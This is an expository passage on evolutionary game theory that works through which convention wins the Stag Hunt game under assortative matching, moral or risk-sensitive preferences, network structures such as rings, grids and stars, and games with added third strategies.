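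People may also fail to notice that switching strategy would change whom they meet. Suppose that r = 0.2 and that partners do depend on current strategies, but everyone gives a best reply to the mix of opponents they have been meeting. If a share x of the population plays Stag, a Hare player meets Stag players in 0.8x of matches, so Stag looks better to Hare players only if x is at least 75 per cent. A Stag player meets other Stag players in 0.2 + 0.8x of matches, so Stag keeps looking better to Stag players as long as x is more than 50 per cent. Between these two values nobody wants to switch, and the population can stay mixed until someone errs.

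In a population of 100, it then takes about 25 errors to reach one of these mixed states from the Stag convention, and about 50 from the Hare convention. Within the mixed range, the population can move in either direction one error at a time. In the tree calculation, the mixed states add the same amount to both conventions' trees, so Hare is stable because it takes more errors to leave. Assortment has made Stag easier to leave, because each person who plays Hare by mistake starts meeting more Hare players and has less reason to switch back.

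When people cluster by place or family, their partners stay the same. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2021), in *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism*, note that many analyses of assortative matching concern people who share a culture, an ethnic group or a religion. Assortative matching can also mean that people who behave alike meet more often, even across such groups. The two kinds of matching can coincide, because neighbours who copy each other come to behave alike. *Positive negative selective assortment* calls this structural assortment, as opposed to selective assortment, where people choose partners by their strategy.

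Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, calculated the index for several groups. It is 1/2 for full siblings whose parents paired up at random, which is above the critical value of 1/3 for Stag and Hare, and 1/4 for half-siblings, which is below it. If graduates go into business in pairs and each school teaches its own way of doing business, the index is the probability that a graduate's partner comes from the same school.

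These figures assume that people get their behaviour from parents or teachers. Bergstrom likewise studied individuals who are hardwired to cooperate or defect, with the more successful type reproducing faster. When a new behaviour passes from parent to child, its carriers often have siblings who carry it too. But in a model of learning, one person's error doesn't change their sibling's behaviour, so the figure of 1/2 for siblings cannot be used directly in the threshold formula.

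Suppose everyone meets their one sibling in 40 per cent of their matches and random members of a large population in the rest. People who revise their strategy copy the one with the higher average payoff in the whole population. The number of errors needed now depends on who makes them.

The population can leave Hare with the fewest errors if siblings err together. Each Stag player then has a Stag sibling, just as if r were 0.4, and about 47 per cent of the population has to err. Leaving Stag takes the fewest errors when each person who errs has a sibling who still plays Stag, because that sibling then earns nothing in 40 per cent of their matches. If 36 per cent of the population errs in this way, Stag and Hare players both earn about 2.2 on average.

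Leaving Stag takes fewer errors than leaving Hare, so Hare is stable. If assortment were by current strategy, with the same index, Stag would be stable. In the sibling model, Stag becomes stable only when siblings meet each other in more than about 55 per cent of their matches.

If people instead choose the best reply to their own mix of opponents, Hare remains stable however often siblings meet, although other states can be stable too when siblings meet often. This follows from a theorem by Marcin Pęski, which Newton uses as a starting point. The theorem implies that in games with two strategies, the state where everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable on any fixed network.

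### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Even with uniform matching, people can behave as if they mostly met their own kind. Alger and Weibull studied players who care partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would earn if the other player did the same as they do. They call such a player *homo moralis*. The second concern resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles that one could want everyone to follow. If π(s, t) is the payoff from playing s against t, *homo moralis* maximizes:

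(1 − κ) × π(s, t) + κ × π(s, s)

Alger and Weibull call the weight κ the degree of morality. It is zero for a selfish player and one for a player who thinks only about what would happen if both players did the same.

When a share x of the population plays Stag, such a player values Stag at 4(1 − κ)x + 4κ and Hare at (1 − κ)(3 − x) + 3κ. The difference is 5(1 − κ)x − 3 + 4κ. Under assortative matching, Stag's average payoff minus Hare's is the same expression with r in place of κ. Selfish players matched with index r therefore have the same threshold as uniformly matched players with moral weight κ = r, and the critical weight is again 1/3.

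Alger and Weibull asked which preferences survive when matching is assortative and players cannot see each other's preferences. They found that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity, r. Suppose everyone plays t except a few newcomers, who play s. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r, so its average payoff is (1 − r) × π(s, t) + r × π(s, s). Residents whose degree of morality is r already choose the strategy that maximizes this expression, so no newcomer can do better by playing something else.

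This test concerns small invasions, and both the Stag and Hare conventions survive it while r is below 3/4. A rare Hare player in the Stag convention earns 2 + r, which is less than the 4 that Stag players earn. A rare Stag player in the Hare convention earns 4r, which is less than the 3 that Hare players earn. The choice between the conventions therefore still depends on how many errors it takes to leave each one.

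Newton combined moral preferences with stochastic stability by replacing the payoffs with the values that players attach to them, then checking which strategy is risk-dominant. With a moral weight κ of 0.4, Stag is worth 4 against Stag and 1.6 against Hare, while Hare is worth 2.4 against Stag and 3 against Hare. Against an opponent equally likely to play either, Stag is worth 2.8 and Hare 2.7, so Stag is risk-dominant. In general, this holds if (1 − κ) × (−1) + 2κ ≥ 0, or κ ≥ 1/3. Stag is then stochastically stable on any fixed network.

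Moral preferences differ from assortment. Best-replying siblings who meet in 40 per cent of their matches stay with Hare if they are selfish, but move to Stag if they have a moral weight of 0.4. The moral weight changes how people value a strategy, whoever their partners are.

Altruism has a similar effect in this game. Suppose people put a weight α on the other player's payoff and 1 − α on their own. Newton's condition for such players gives a critical weight of 1/4. Playing Stag instead of Hare raises a Stag partner's payoff by 4 and lowers a Hare partner's by 1. The gain outweighs the loss when the partner is equally likely to play either, so a fairly small altruistic weight is enough.

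The players need not all follow the same behavioural rule. Newton (2021), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules*, proved that if several rules each favour the same convention in the sense of Pęski's theorem, a population that mixes them favours it too. Stag therefore remains stable if some people have a moral weight above 1/3 and the rest have an altruistic weight above 1/4. Newton's result does not guarantee this if some people are selfish.

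Assortment can change over time. Wu's *Evolving assortativity and social conventions* combines assortative matching, majority voting and stochastic stability. If one strategy is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, it satisfies Newton's condition at every weight, so changes in assortment don't affect which convention is selected. In Stag and Hare the two criteria conflict, so the selected convention can change whenever the assortment index crosses 1/3.

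### When people care about risk

Average payoffs don't show how much payoffs vary from match to match. A Stag player earns either 4 or nothing, while a Hare player earns either 3 or 2. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) model people who take this variation into account, using the same payoffs as the running example. Matching in their model is uniform, so it isolates the effect of attitudes to risk.

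In the model, people value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) × log E[exp(βR)], where E is the expected value. People with a positive β seek risk because they give more weight to high payoffs, while those with a negative β avoid risk because they give more weight to low ones. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the expected payoff.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that large populations select Stag if people are sufficiently risk-seeking and Hare if they are sufficiently risk-averse, with either uniform or logit errors. For uniform errors, their formula puts the threshold between the two outcomes at a risk attitude β of about 0.28. Someone with that attitude values an even chance of 4 or nothing at about 2.5, compared with its expected value of 2.

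Unlike the people in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, who react to the payoff from the match they actually played, these people still evaluate all the opponents they might meet. Matching probabilities therefore affect their choices, and a model can combine their attitude to risk with assortment by current strategy.

The critical index is the value of r at which Stag and Hare are worth the same when half the population plays each. It is 1/3 for people who care only about their average payoff. It rises to 0.44 at β = −0.1, where an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 1.8, and to 0.76 at β = −0.5, where the same chance is worth 1.13. Assortment makes a Stag player less likely to get nothing, but people who strongly dislike that risk need to meet their own kind in most matches before they prefer Stag.

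## Does a fixed network change which convention wins?

Relatives, neighbours and colleagues keep meeting each other whatever strategies they play. Game theorists represent these relationships as a network, with a link between any two people who play each other. In the models below, each person plays one strategy against everyone they are linked to, and anyone who revises their strategy chooses the best reply to what those people are playing.

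Hare is then a person's best reply if more than 40 per cent of their neighbours play it. The threshold is the same as under uniform matching, but each person applies it to their own neighbours, so it now matters which people err as well as how many.

### How Hare spreads around a ring

Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) places N people in a circle and has each play the k nearest people on either side. Weidenholzer works through the result using the radius and coradius.

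Suppose everyone plays Stag and k adjacent people switch to Hare by mistake. The person next to this block has k Hare neighbours on one side and k Stag neighbours on the other. Against an even split, Hare earns 2.5 on average and Stag earns 2, so this person switches to Hare if they revise before anyone in the block switches back. Once k + 1 adjacent people play Hare, each of them has at least k Hare neighbours and no reason to switch back. The block then grows at both ends until it covers the ring. Moving everyone from Stag to Hare therefore takes at most k mistakes, however many people there are.

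Any k + 1 adjacent Hare players keep playing Hare until one of them errs. Leaving the Hare convention therefore requires an error in every stretch of k + 1 people around the circle, which takes at least N/(k + 1) errors. Hare is the only stochastically stable convention if N/(k + 1) is greater than k, which is true whenever N exceeds (k + 1)².

With 101 people and two neighbours on each side, two errors are enough to leave Stag, and leaving Hare takes at least 34. Under uniform matching, the numbers were 40 and 60. The ring selects the same convention, but by contagion from a small group instead of a simultaneous change by a large part of the population. (This also makes the change much faster in large populations.)

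The argument works only if people revise at different times. If Stag and Hare alternate around a ring where each person has one neighbour on either side, each person's neighbours both play the other strategy. If everyone revised at once, they would all switch strategies every period and never agree. Weidenholzer avoids this by giving each person some chance of not revising.

On other networks, a small group may not be enough. Suppose 100 people live on a ten-by-ten grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone has four neighbours. The threshold in Stag and Hare is 40 per cent, so Hare is the best reply for anyone with at least two Hare neighbours. Four Hare players in a square sustain each other, but everyone next to the square has only one Hare neighbour, so Hare doesn't spread. Blume (1993) showed in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* that two adjacent players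 can convert such a grid if the threshold is below one quarter, because a single neighbour is then enough.

Ten errors along a diagonal are enough to reach Hare. The people beside the diagonal then each have two Hare neighbours, and if they revise first, Hare fills the grid. Leaving Hare takes at least 25 errors, because someone has to err in each of the 25 two-by-two squares that make up the grid. Hare is stable again because it takes fewer errors to reach than to leave, but showing this required a new count of errors for this network. Two other arguments are more general. One applies to logit errors, and the other also covers uniform errors.

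### Logit errors and the potential function

Under the logit rule, a single formula covers every network. Blume derived the result for lattices, and *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) notes that it extends to any network. The argument uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each state of the population. Whenever one person switches strategy, this number changes by exactly as much as that person's payoff. If payoffs add up over neighbours, a potential function for Stag and Hare is:

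V = 2 × (number of links between two Stag players) + 3 × (number of links between two Hare players)

To check this, suppose a person with s Stag neighbours and h Hare neighbours switches from Hare to Stag. Their payoff changes from 2s + 3h to 4s, a change of 2s − 3h. The switch creates s links between Stag players and removes h links between Hare players, so V also changes by 2s − 3h.

If people revise one at a time, the long-run share of time the population spends in each state is proportional to exp(V/η), where V is the state's potential and η is the amount of noise. This is because, when two states differ in one person's strategy, the probability of moving from the first to the second, divided by the probability of moving back, is exp(change in V/η). With these shares, the population makes each move as often as its reverse, so the shares stay the same. As noise vanishes, the share of time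 spent in the states with the highest potential approaches one. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) finds the stable states of large random networks in the same way, by looking for the states with the highest potential.

When everyone plays Hare, every link adds 3 to the potential. In any other state of a connected network, at least one link adds only 2 or 0. Hare is therefore the only stochastically stable convention.

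The time spent at the Stag convention, divided by the time at the Hare convention, is exp(−M/η), where M is the number of links. This ratio is the same for a ring and a grid with 100 people and four neighbours each, because both have 200 links. The formula also agrees with the earlier calculation for 101 people under uniform matching, where leaving Hare took a total loss of 91.5 and leaving Stag took 41, a difference of 50.5. Every pair is linked in that case, which gives 5,050 links, and dividing by 100 because payoffs were averaged over 100 opponents also gives 50.5.

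The formula assumes that each link matters equally to the people at both ends, which may not hold if one person influences the other more. It also requires logit errors. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) shows that with more than two strategies, logit errors can select a convention that is not risk-dominant in every pairwise comparison.

### One error at the centre of a star

In a star network, one person at the hub is linked to everyone else, and the others are linked only to the hub. Suppose everyone plays Hare and the hub switches to Stag by mistake. Everyone else's only neighbour now plays Stag, so Stag is their best reply. If enough of them revise before the hub does, the hub has no reason to switch back, and the whole population moves to Stag. One error at the hub is also enough to move everyone from Stag to Hare, so both conventions are stochastically stable with uniform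 errors.

How much time the population spends at each convention depends on the order in which people revise. Suppose four people surround the hub, and everyone revises one at a time in random order. After the hub switches to Stag, at least three of the four must follow before the hub revises again for the population to reach Stag. The hub is equally likely to be in any of the five places in the order, so this happens with probability 2/5. After the hub switches from Stag to Hare, only two need to follow, so the population reaches Hare with probability 3/5. As errors become rare, the population spends 60 per cent of its time at Hare and 40 per cent at Stag.

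Logit errors make Hare the only stable convention because the hub's probability of erring depends on how much it would lose. With four neighbours, the hub loses 12 by leaving the Hare convention and 8 by leaving the Stag convention. If two neighbours err first, the total loss falls to 8 for leaving Hare and 4 for leaving Stag.

### Why Hare is stable on every network

A network can make Stag stable too, as the star does. But Pęski (2010) proved in *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics* that no network can make Hare unstable, whether errors are uniform or depend on the payoff lost. The result for uniform errors settled a question that had been open for years.

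The proof compares two states of the same population, s and t, chosen so that everyone plays Hare in at least one of them. Costs are asymmetric toward Hare if, for every such pair and every move from s to another state s′, there is a move from t to some t′ with these properties:

- Everyone who plays Hare in t still plays Hare in t′.
- Everyone plays Hare in at least one of s′ and t′.
- The move from t to t′ costs no more than the move from s to s′.

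The argument uses two copies of the population, one that starts with everyone playing Hare and one that starts with everyone playing Stag. The first copy follows the path of least resistance to Stag. Asymmetry means that the second copy can respond to each step with no greater resistance, so that each player always plays Hare in at least one copy. Once everyone in the first copy plays Stag, everyone in the second must play Hare. The second copy has therefore moved from Stag to Hare with no greater total resistance than the first faced in moving from Hare to Stag.

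This compares the two conventions directly, but a network may also have mixed states that nobody wants to leave. Suppose there are two villages of 11 people, everyone is linked to everyone else in their own village, and one friendship connects the villages. If one village plays Stag and the other plays Hare, nobody wants to switch. Turning a Stag village to Hare takes four errors, and turning a Hare village to Stag takes six. The lowest-resistance tree has a total resistance of 12 if it is rooted at the state where both villages play Hare, 14 if only one does, and 18 if both play Stag. So only the state in which both villages play Hare is stochastically stable, although the population can stay divided for a long time. Pęski's theorem also covers networks with such mixed states.

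We still have to show that risk dominance makes costs asymmetric. Suppose Alice plays Hare in s, where seven of her ten neighbours play Hare and three play Stag. If she switches to Stag, she loses 7 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 15. In the second copy, she has to switch to Hare only if she plays Stag in t.

The three neighbours who play Stag in s must play Hare in t, so Alice has at most seven Stag neighbours in t. She therefore loses at most 7 × 2 − 3 × 3 = 5 by switching from Stag to Hare in t. With any number of neighbours, she loses at least 1 more per neighbour by leaving Hare in s than by leaving Stag in t. That 1 is how much more Hare earns than Stag in total against one Stag player and one Hare player, and this advantage makes Hare risk-dominant.

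With logit errors, the larger loss means a higher cost. With uniform errors, if Alice's switch to Hare in t is an error, so is her switch to Stag in s, and both cost 1. When several people revise at once, their costs add up. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the network, and it still holds if some neighbours matter more than others or if Alice gives Bob more weight than he gives her.

### When is Hare the only stable convention?

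With uniform errors, Stag can be stable alongside Hare even when nobody is at the centre of the network. Suppose everyone has exactly three neighbours, as in a honeycomb. A person with two Stag neighbours and one Hare neighbour earns 8 by playing Stag and 7 by playing Hare. With one Stag neighbour and two Hare neighbours, they earn 4 by playing Stag and 8 by playing Hare. Everyone therefore follows the majority of their neighbours. Uniform errors don't depend on the size of these payoff differences, so the model stays the same if Stag and Hare trade places. Both conventions are then stable, and the population spends the same share of time at each for every error probability.

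Pęski gave a sufficient condition for uniqueness, which Opolot, in *On the relationship between p-dominance and stochastic stability in network games*, states in terms of the smallest odd number of neighbours that anyone has. Call this number δ, and suppose a strategy is the only best reply whenever at least a share p of a person's neighbours play it. Its convention is uniquely stable if:

p ≤ ½ × (1 − 1/δ)

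The idea behind the condition, as Nax and Newton (2022) explain in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, is that Hare has to keep its advantage even if one neighbour switches to Stag by mistake and stays there. Suppose a person has seven neighbours, one of whom is stuck on Stag. If the other six split evenly, three of the seven play Hare, or 43 per cent, which is still above the 40 per cent threshold. With three neighbours, one stuck on Stag and the others split, only one third play Hare, so Stag is the better reply.

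An even number of neighbours causes no difficulty. For example, a player may have four neighbours, one of whom is stuck on Stag. If each of the other three plays Hare in at least one of two states, then at least two of them play Hare in the same state, and those two are half of all four neighbours. In Stag and Hare, the condition therefore holds on every network where nobody has one, three or five neighbours.

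The condition gives no information about the star, where δ is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. It can also fail on sparse networks where Hare is uniquely stable. Opolot offers another test for these networks, based on how contagion spreads outward from a starting person. Everyone at least two steps away has some share of neighbours who are nearer to the starting person, and the test uses the smallest such share across all these people and all starting points. If this share is at least p and some two people are at least seven steps apart, the p-dominant convention is uniquely stable. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, the share is one half, so Hare passes the test if there are at least 14 people. On a honeycomb, the share is only one third, so the test doesn't apply.

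### Mixed rules and deeper reasoning

Newton's theorem on mixed populations, which the previous section applied to moral and altruistic players, holds because combining asymmetric rules preserves their asymmetry. *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, an earlier draft of the same article, gives three cases. Alice may follow different rules at different times, Alice and Bob may follow different rules, and they may revise together or separately.

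If Alice sometimes makes uniform errors and sometimes logit errors, the cost of each of her moves is the lower of its costs under the two rules. Newton proved that if the costs under both rules are asymmetric toward Hare, these lower costs are too. The asymmetry also holds when chance decides whether Alice or Bob revises, and when they revise independently at the same time, in which case their costs add up. Checking each person's rule separately is therefore enough. Hare remains stable if some people make uniform errors, others make logit errors, and others switch only when they gain more than some fixed amount.

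The result does not extend to every rule. If groups of neighbours can agree to switch together, Newton's condition requires the selected convention to be payoff-dominant within the group as well as risk-dominant outside it. Hare fails this test because people who switch to Stag together earn 4 from each other instead of 3. If people instead imitate successful neighbours, the selected strategy has to be payoff-dominant and earn at least as much as the other strategy when the two meet. Hare is not payoff-dominant, and Stag earns less than Hare when they meet, so imitation needs a separate analysis.

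Best-reply models also assume that people expect their neighbours to keep doing what they are doing now. Nax and Newton relax this assumption. In their model, a level-1 player gives a best reply to current behaviour, a level-2 player gives a best reply to what level-1 players would do next, and so on.

Deeper reasoning can make coordination harder in the short run. Suppose Alice plays Stag, Bob plays Hare, and both are level-2 players. Each expects the other to switch to match them, so neither switches, and without errors they never coordinate. Two level-1 players would coordinate as soon as one revised and the other did not.

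Nax and Newton proved that Hare is stable in the long run at every level of reasoning, for logit errors on any network, including when people reason at different levels. The proof again uses two states, with each person playing Hare in at least one of them. When people predict their neighbours' best replies to these states, each person also plays Hare in at least one of the two predictions. Alice's errors are therefore biased toward Hare in the same way as before, even if her predictions are wrong.

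With uniform errors Hare is also stable, though not always uniquely. For example, it isn't uniquely stable when Alice and Bob are the only players, because each has only one neighbour. The theorem also covers other kinds of prediction, such as expecting everyone to adopt the strategy that most people play now. It doesn't cover people who expect everyone to adopt the less popular strategy. If most people play Hare in both states, such a person predicts Stag both times.

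### When errors depend on the current convention

All these results assume that the chance of an error depends at most on the payoff it loses. Following Bergin and Lipman's objection, Stag becomes stable under uniform matching if people in its basin err with probability ε² instead of ε.

On the ring with 101 people and two neighbours on each side, the same change makes little difference. The two errors needed to leave Stag count as four, while leaving Hare still takes at least 34. Weidenholzer credits this reply to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. The number of errors that start a contagion doesn't depend on the size of the population, while the number needed to stop Hare from spreading back grows with it. If people in the Stag convention err with probability ε^m, Hare is stable on a ring with k neighbours on each side once the population N exceeds m × k × (k + 1). For m = 10 and k = 2, that means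 more than 60 people.

A large population doesn't help Hare win if Hare cannot spread. Suppose people in the two villages of 11 err with probability ε² when their own village mostly plays Stag. Turning a Stag village to Hare then takes four errors, which count as eight because each has probability ε², while turning a Hare village to Stag takes six. Stag is now stable in both villages. Adding more villages doesn't change this if they are also joined by single friendships, because one Hare friend elsewhere isn't enough to make anyone switch. Clustering can therefore change which convention wins when it stops a convention from spreading between villages and errors depend on the current convention.

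### When people err on purpose

An error may also be a deliberate attempt to change a convention. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) models two groups, rich and poor, who must agree on a contract. The poor prefer an equal contract and the rich an unequal one. If errors are fully intentional, people depart from the current convention only when their own group would gain from the alternative. The paper's examples include strikes, land invasions and defiance of segregated seating on buses.

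Suppose the equal contract gives each side 3, the unequal one gives the rich 4 and the poor 1, and people who disagree get nothing. The equal contract is risk-dominant and has the larger total payoff. With 100 people in each group, the unequal convention ends when 58 poor people insist on equality, because the rich then do better by agreeing. The equal convention ends when 75 rich people insist on the unequal contract. The equal convention is stable because it takes more errors to leave.

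If there are 200 poor people and still 100 rich, ending the unequal convention takes 115 errors and ending the equal one still takes 75. The unequal convention is now stable, although it is neither efficient nor risk-dominant. The larger group is at a disadvantage because more of its members have to act at the same time. If errors were random, equality would be stable, because 25 rich people accepting it by mistake would be enough to end the unequal convention.

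Hwang and colleagues proved that a risk-dominated, unequal convention can also be stable when people are matched locally, as on Ellison's ring. On more general networks between the two groups, it can be stable if the poor interact mostly within a small area while the rich have wider connections. But intentional errors don't always favour inequality. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues combined intentional errors with logit errors and found that the Egalitarian bargaining solution, which gives both sides equal gains, becomes the long-run norm.

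In Stag and Hare, everyone prefers the Stag convention. If all errors were intentional, nobody would leave Stag by mistake, and Stag would be the only stable convention on any connected network. If errors toward Hare still happen but are rarer, with probability equal to a fixed power of ε, the contagion argument applies again, and Hare is stable on a large enough ring.

### When people have lasting tastes

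Errors are temporary, but people may also differ permanently in how much they like each strategy. In *Fuzzy Conventions*, Pęski (2021) studies a model without errors in which each person has a fixed random taste, and looks for states in which everyone is playing a best reply. In these states, there are usually some people playing each strategy. The results are for large networks in which no single neighbour has much influence.

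Suppose 10 per cent of people always play Stag because they like it, another 10 per cent always play Hare for the same reason, and the rest care only about the payoffs of the game. If everyone is linked to everyone else, there are two stable outcomes. Either only the committed 10 per cent play Stag, or everyone does except the 10 per cent committed to Hare. In a population of many separate groups like this, each group can settle on either outcome, so the overall share of Stag players can be almost anything between 10 and 90 per cent.

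Pęski proved that other networks, such as certain two-dimensional lattices, have essentially only one outcome. To find it, let P(x) be the share of people who would choose Stag if a share x of their neighbours played it. The selected outcome, which Pęski calls random-utility dominant, is the value of x that maximizes:

∫₀ˣ (y − P⁻¹(y)) dy

In the example, P is 0.1 when x is below 60 per cent and 0.9 when x is above 60 per cent. Moving from the low outcome to the high one changes the integral by −0.08, so the low outcome, in which 10 per cent play Stag, is selected. As tastes become less important, the selected outcome approaches the risk-dominant convention.

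The proof uses contagion. On a ring, a stretch of people whose tastes resist switching can stop the spread, so Pęski uses a two-dimensional lattice. Every sufficiently large network of this kind also has an equilibrium close to the selected outcome, so this is the only outcome that doesn't depend on the network.

Tastes can also change which outcome wins. If the share of people committed to Stag exceeds the share committed to Hare by more than 20 percentage points, the integral is larger at the high outcome, so that outcome is selected. For example, if 40 per cent are committed to Stag and 10 per cent to Hare, 90 per cent of people play Stag in that outcome.

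## What does a third strategy change?

In a game with two strategies, one is the better reply to an even split of opponents unless the two tie. With three strategies, the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Miękisz describes a game in which each strategy risk-dominates the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. On a ring with logit errors, the stable convention is the one with the lowest payoff, because leaving it means a payoff loss of 4, while leaving either of the others means a loss of only 2.

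Even a strategy that risk-dominates both of the others may not be stable. The third strategy can be the best reply to a mix of the other two, and pairwise comparisons don't cover that case.

### Half-dominance

A strategy is p-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least a share p of a person's opponents play it, whatever the rest do. It is half-dominant if this holds for p = 1/2. Half-dominance is the same as risk dominance when there are two strategies, but it is a stronger requirement when there are more, and many games with more than two strategies have no half-dominant strategy.

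If one strategy is half-dominant, the earlier counts of errors carry over. Under uniform matching, errors by at most half the population are enough to reach the half-dominant convention, while leaving it takes errors by more than half. Contagion on the ring also works as before, because a person adopts the strategy when half of their neighbours play it. Weidenholzer reports that a half-dominant strategy is the only stable one under uniform matching if the population is sufficiently large, and on a ring with k neighbours on each side if the population exceeds (k + 1)². Both results assume uniform errors.

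Ellison proved the same for the grid on which everyone has four neighbours. Two errors at diagonally opposite corners of a small square can create a self-sustaining block of four, and single further errors then extend the block one row at a time. The modified coradius is therefore at most 2, while leaving the convention takes at least as many errors as there are people along the grid's shorter side.

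### A game in which the ring and uniform matching disagree

In the games below, strategy A risk-dominates both B and C, B is A's main rival, and errors toward C can allow play to move from A to B. Weidenholzer's survey takes the following example from Young.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Against an even split between A and B, A earns 6.5 and B earns 6. Against an even split between A and C, A earns 4 and C earns 3, but B earns 5. So none of the three strategies is half-dominant.

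Suppose 101 people are matched uniformly and everyone plays A. If the errors are all switches to B, it takes 60 to make B as good as A. Only 38 are needed if they are switches to C. A remaining A player then earns a total of 8 × 62 = 496, while B would earn 500, so the A players can all move to B, and those who erred follow. Leaving B takes 40 errors, all switches to A, and moving from C to B takes 13. B is stochastically stable because its radius, 40, is greater than its coradius, 38.

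Errors toward C help B so much because B's advantage over A is larger against a C player (5) than against another B player (2). *Positive feedback in coordination games* describes Kandori and Rob's marginal bandwagon property, which rules this out. It requires each strategy's advantage over any other to be greatest against people who play that strategy. When the property holds, the quickest way to make B overtake A is to switch people to B.

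When the same people are arranged on a ring, each has one neighbour on each side. If everyone plays B and one person switches to A, each of that person's neighbours faces one A player and one B player. A neighbour would earn 13 in total from playing A and 12 from playing B, so A can spread around the ring. One switch to A can also spread A when everyone starts with C. The A player's neighbours, who face one A and one C, switch to B, and B spreads outward through the C players. As long as the original A player has not revised, A can then spread through the players who have switched to B.

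On a ring of five or more people, leaving A takes at least two errors, while reaching it takes one. A single B player does not induce anyone to switch. A single C player may induce both neighbours to switch to B, but the C player then switches to B too, and A spreads back from both sides. The ring therefore selects A, whereas uniform matching selects B.

In both cases people play best replies and make uniform errors, so the difference comes entirely from who meets whom. Under uniform matching, an error toward C makes B a little more attractive to everyone. On the ring, it makes B much more attractive to two people and does not directly affect the others.

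Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2007), in *Partial bandwagon effects and local interactions*, studied such games on the ring. According to Weidenholzer's survey, they found that if everyone has two neighbours, a strategy that risk-dominates each of the others is always selected in games with three strategies, but may not be in games with more. In one of their examples the stable states are mixed, so different conventions coexist in the long run.

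### When the kind of error and the number of people matter

Half-dominance does not guarantee selection with logit errors. Miękisz, in *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, analysed a game on a ring with two neighbours each. With the strategies relabelled to match the previous example, and with one particular value for the payoff that varies, the payoffs are:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
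|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 1.5 | 0 | 1.4 |

A is half-dominant, and its convention has the highest payoff. With uniform errors, one error is enough to reach A from either of the other conventions. Leaving A takes an error by every second person, because two adjacent A players keep each other playing A. For ten people, the lowest-resistance tree has a total resistance of 2 for A and 6 for B, so A is stable.

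With logit errors, the first person to switch from A to C loses 3. The next person along has one neighbour playing A and one playing C, and earns 3 from A and 2.9 from C, so switching to C loses only 0.1. C can spread around the ring through such switches, and the last person loses nothing by switching. For n people, the losses in moving from A to C add up to 3 + 0.1(n − 2). Once everyone plays C, the first person to switch to B loses 2.8, and B then spreads without further losses.

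Leaving B for A costs 4, all of it in the first switch. The two trees that matter are:

- A's tree, in which C leads to B and B leads to A, costs 2.8 + 4 = 6.8.
- B's tree, in which A leads to C and C leads to B, costs 3 + 0.1(n − 2) + 2.8 = 5.8 + 0.1(n − 2).

B is therefore stable with fewer than 12 people, and A is stable with more. At exactly 12, the payoff losses are equal. In general, if C earns 1 + α against itself, with α below 0.5, the switch comes at 2 + 1/(0.5 − α) people, which is 102 when α = 0.49. At α = 0.5, C ties with A at the edge of each block, so creeping involves no payoff loss and B is stable on a ring of any size.

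This cannot happen with two strategies, where the potential function and Pęski's theorem both lead to the risk-dominant convention. Miękisz's game has no potential function. Half-dominance makes A the best reply to an even split but doesn't determine the margin, and a logit error is likely when the margin is small. Miękisz cites Blume's sufficient condition for logit errors, which is that the smallest loss per match from leaving A must exceed the largest loss from leaving another convention for A. Here the losses are 1.5 and 2, so the condition fails.

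### Adding a strategy that nobody should play

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against every possible opponent. A person who gives best replies never chooses such a strategy, but adding one to a game can still change which outcomes are stable. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, proved that under best replies and uniform matching, any strict Nash equilibrium can become the only stable outcome if one adds a single suitable strategy that all the original ones dominate.

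The example in Weidenholzer's survey has the payoffs of Stag and Hare, plus a third strategy, here called Spoil. W is a positive number.

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare | Other plays Spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 | −W |
| **Hare** | 2 | 3 | −2W |
| **Spoil** | −3W | −3W | −3W |

Spoil earns less than Stag or Hare against every opponent, but playing it hurts Hare opponents twice as much as Stag opponents. Suppose 101 people are matched uniformly, all play Hare, and one switches to Spoil by mistake. Each remaining Hare player faces 99 Hare players and one Spoil player, so they earn a total of 297 − 2W from Hare and would earn −W from Stag. Stag is the better reply if W is more than 297. The other 100 people can then switch to Stag, and the person who erred follows. Spoil players only make Stag more attractive relative to Hare, so leaving Stag still takes 40 errors. Leaving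 Hare now takes one error instead of 60, which makes Stag the stable convention.

Smaller losses can also reverse the outcome. With W = 10, Stag overtakes Hare after 24 people switch to Spoil, which is still fewer than 40. In a large population, any W above 4.5 is enough, because less than 40 per cent of the population then has to err.

With logit errors, adding this strategy changes nothing. If W is 300, the first person to switch from Hare to Spoil gives up an average of 903 per match, far more than the total of 91.5 that people must give up to leave Hare by switching to Stag. A different dominated strategy would make Stag stable with logit errors too. Suppose Spoil earned −0.1 against everyone, while Stag earned 300 and Hare earned 0 against Spoil. The first person to switch to Spoil would then give up only 3.1, and everyone else would prefer Stag.

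On a ring with one neighbour on each side, Spoil turns people away from Hare more easily, but its effect spreads less widely. If everyone plays Hare and one person switches to Spoil, each neighbour earns 3 − 2W by playing Hare and −W by playing Stag, so they prefer Stag whenever W exceeds 3. After they switch, the person between them does too, which leaves three Stag players in a row. Hare then spreads back from both ends, as it does without Spoil, as long as at least two adjacent Hare players remain. With five or more people, one error is enough to move the ring from Stag to Hare, but leaving Hare takes more than one, so Hare stays stable however large W is.

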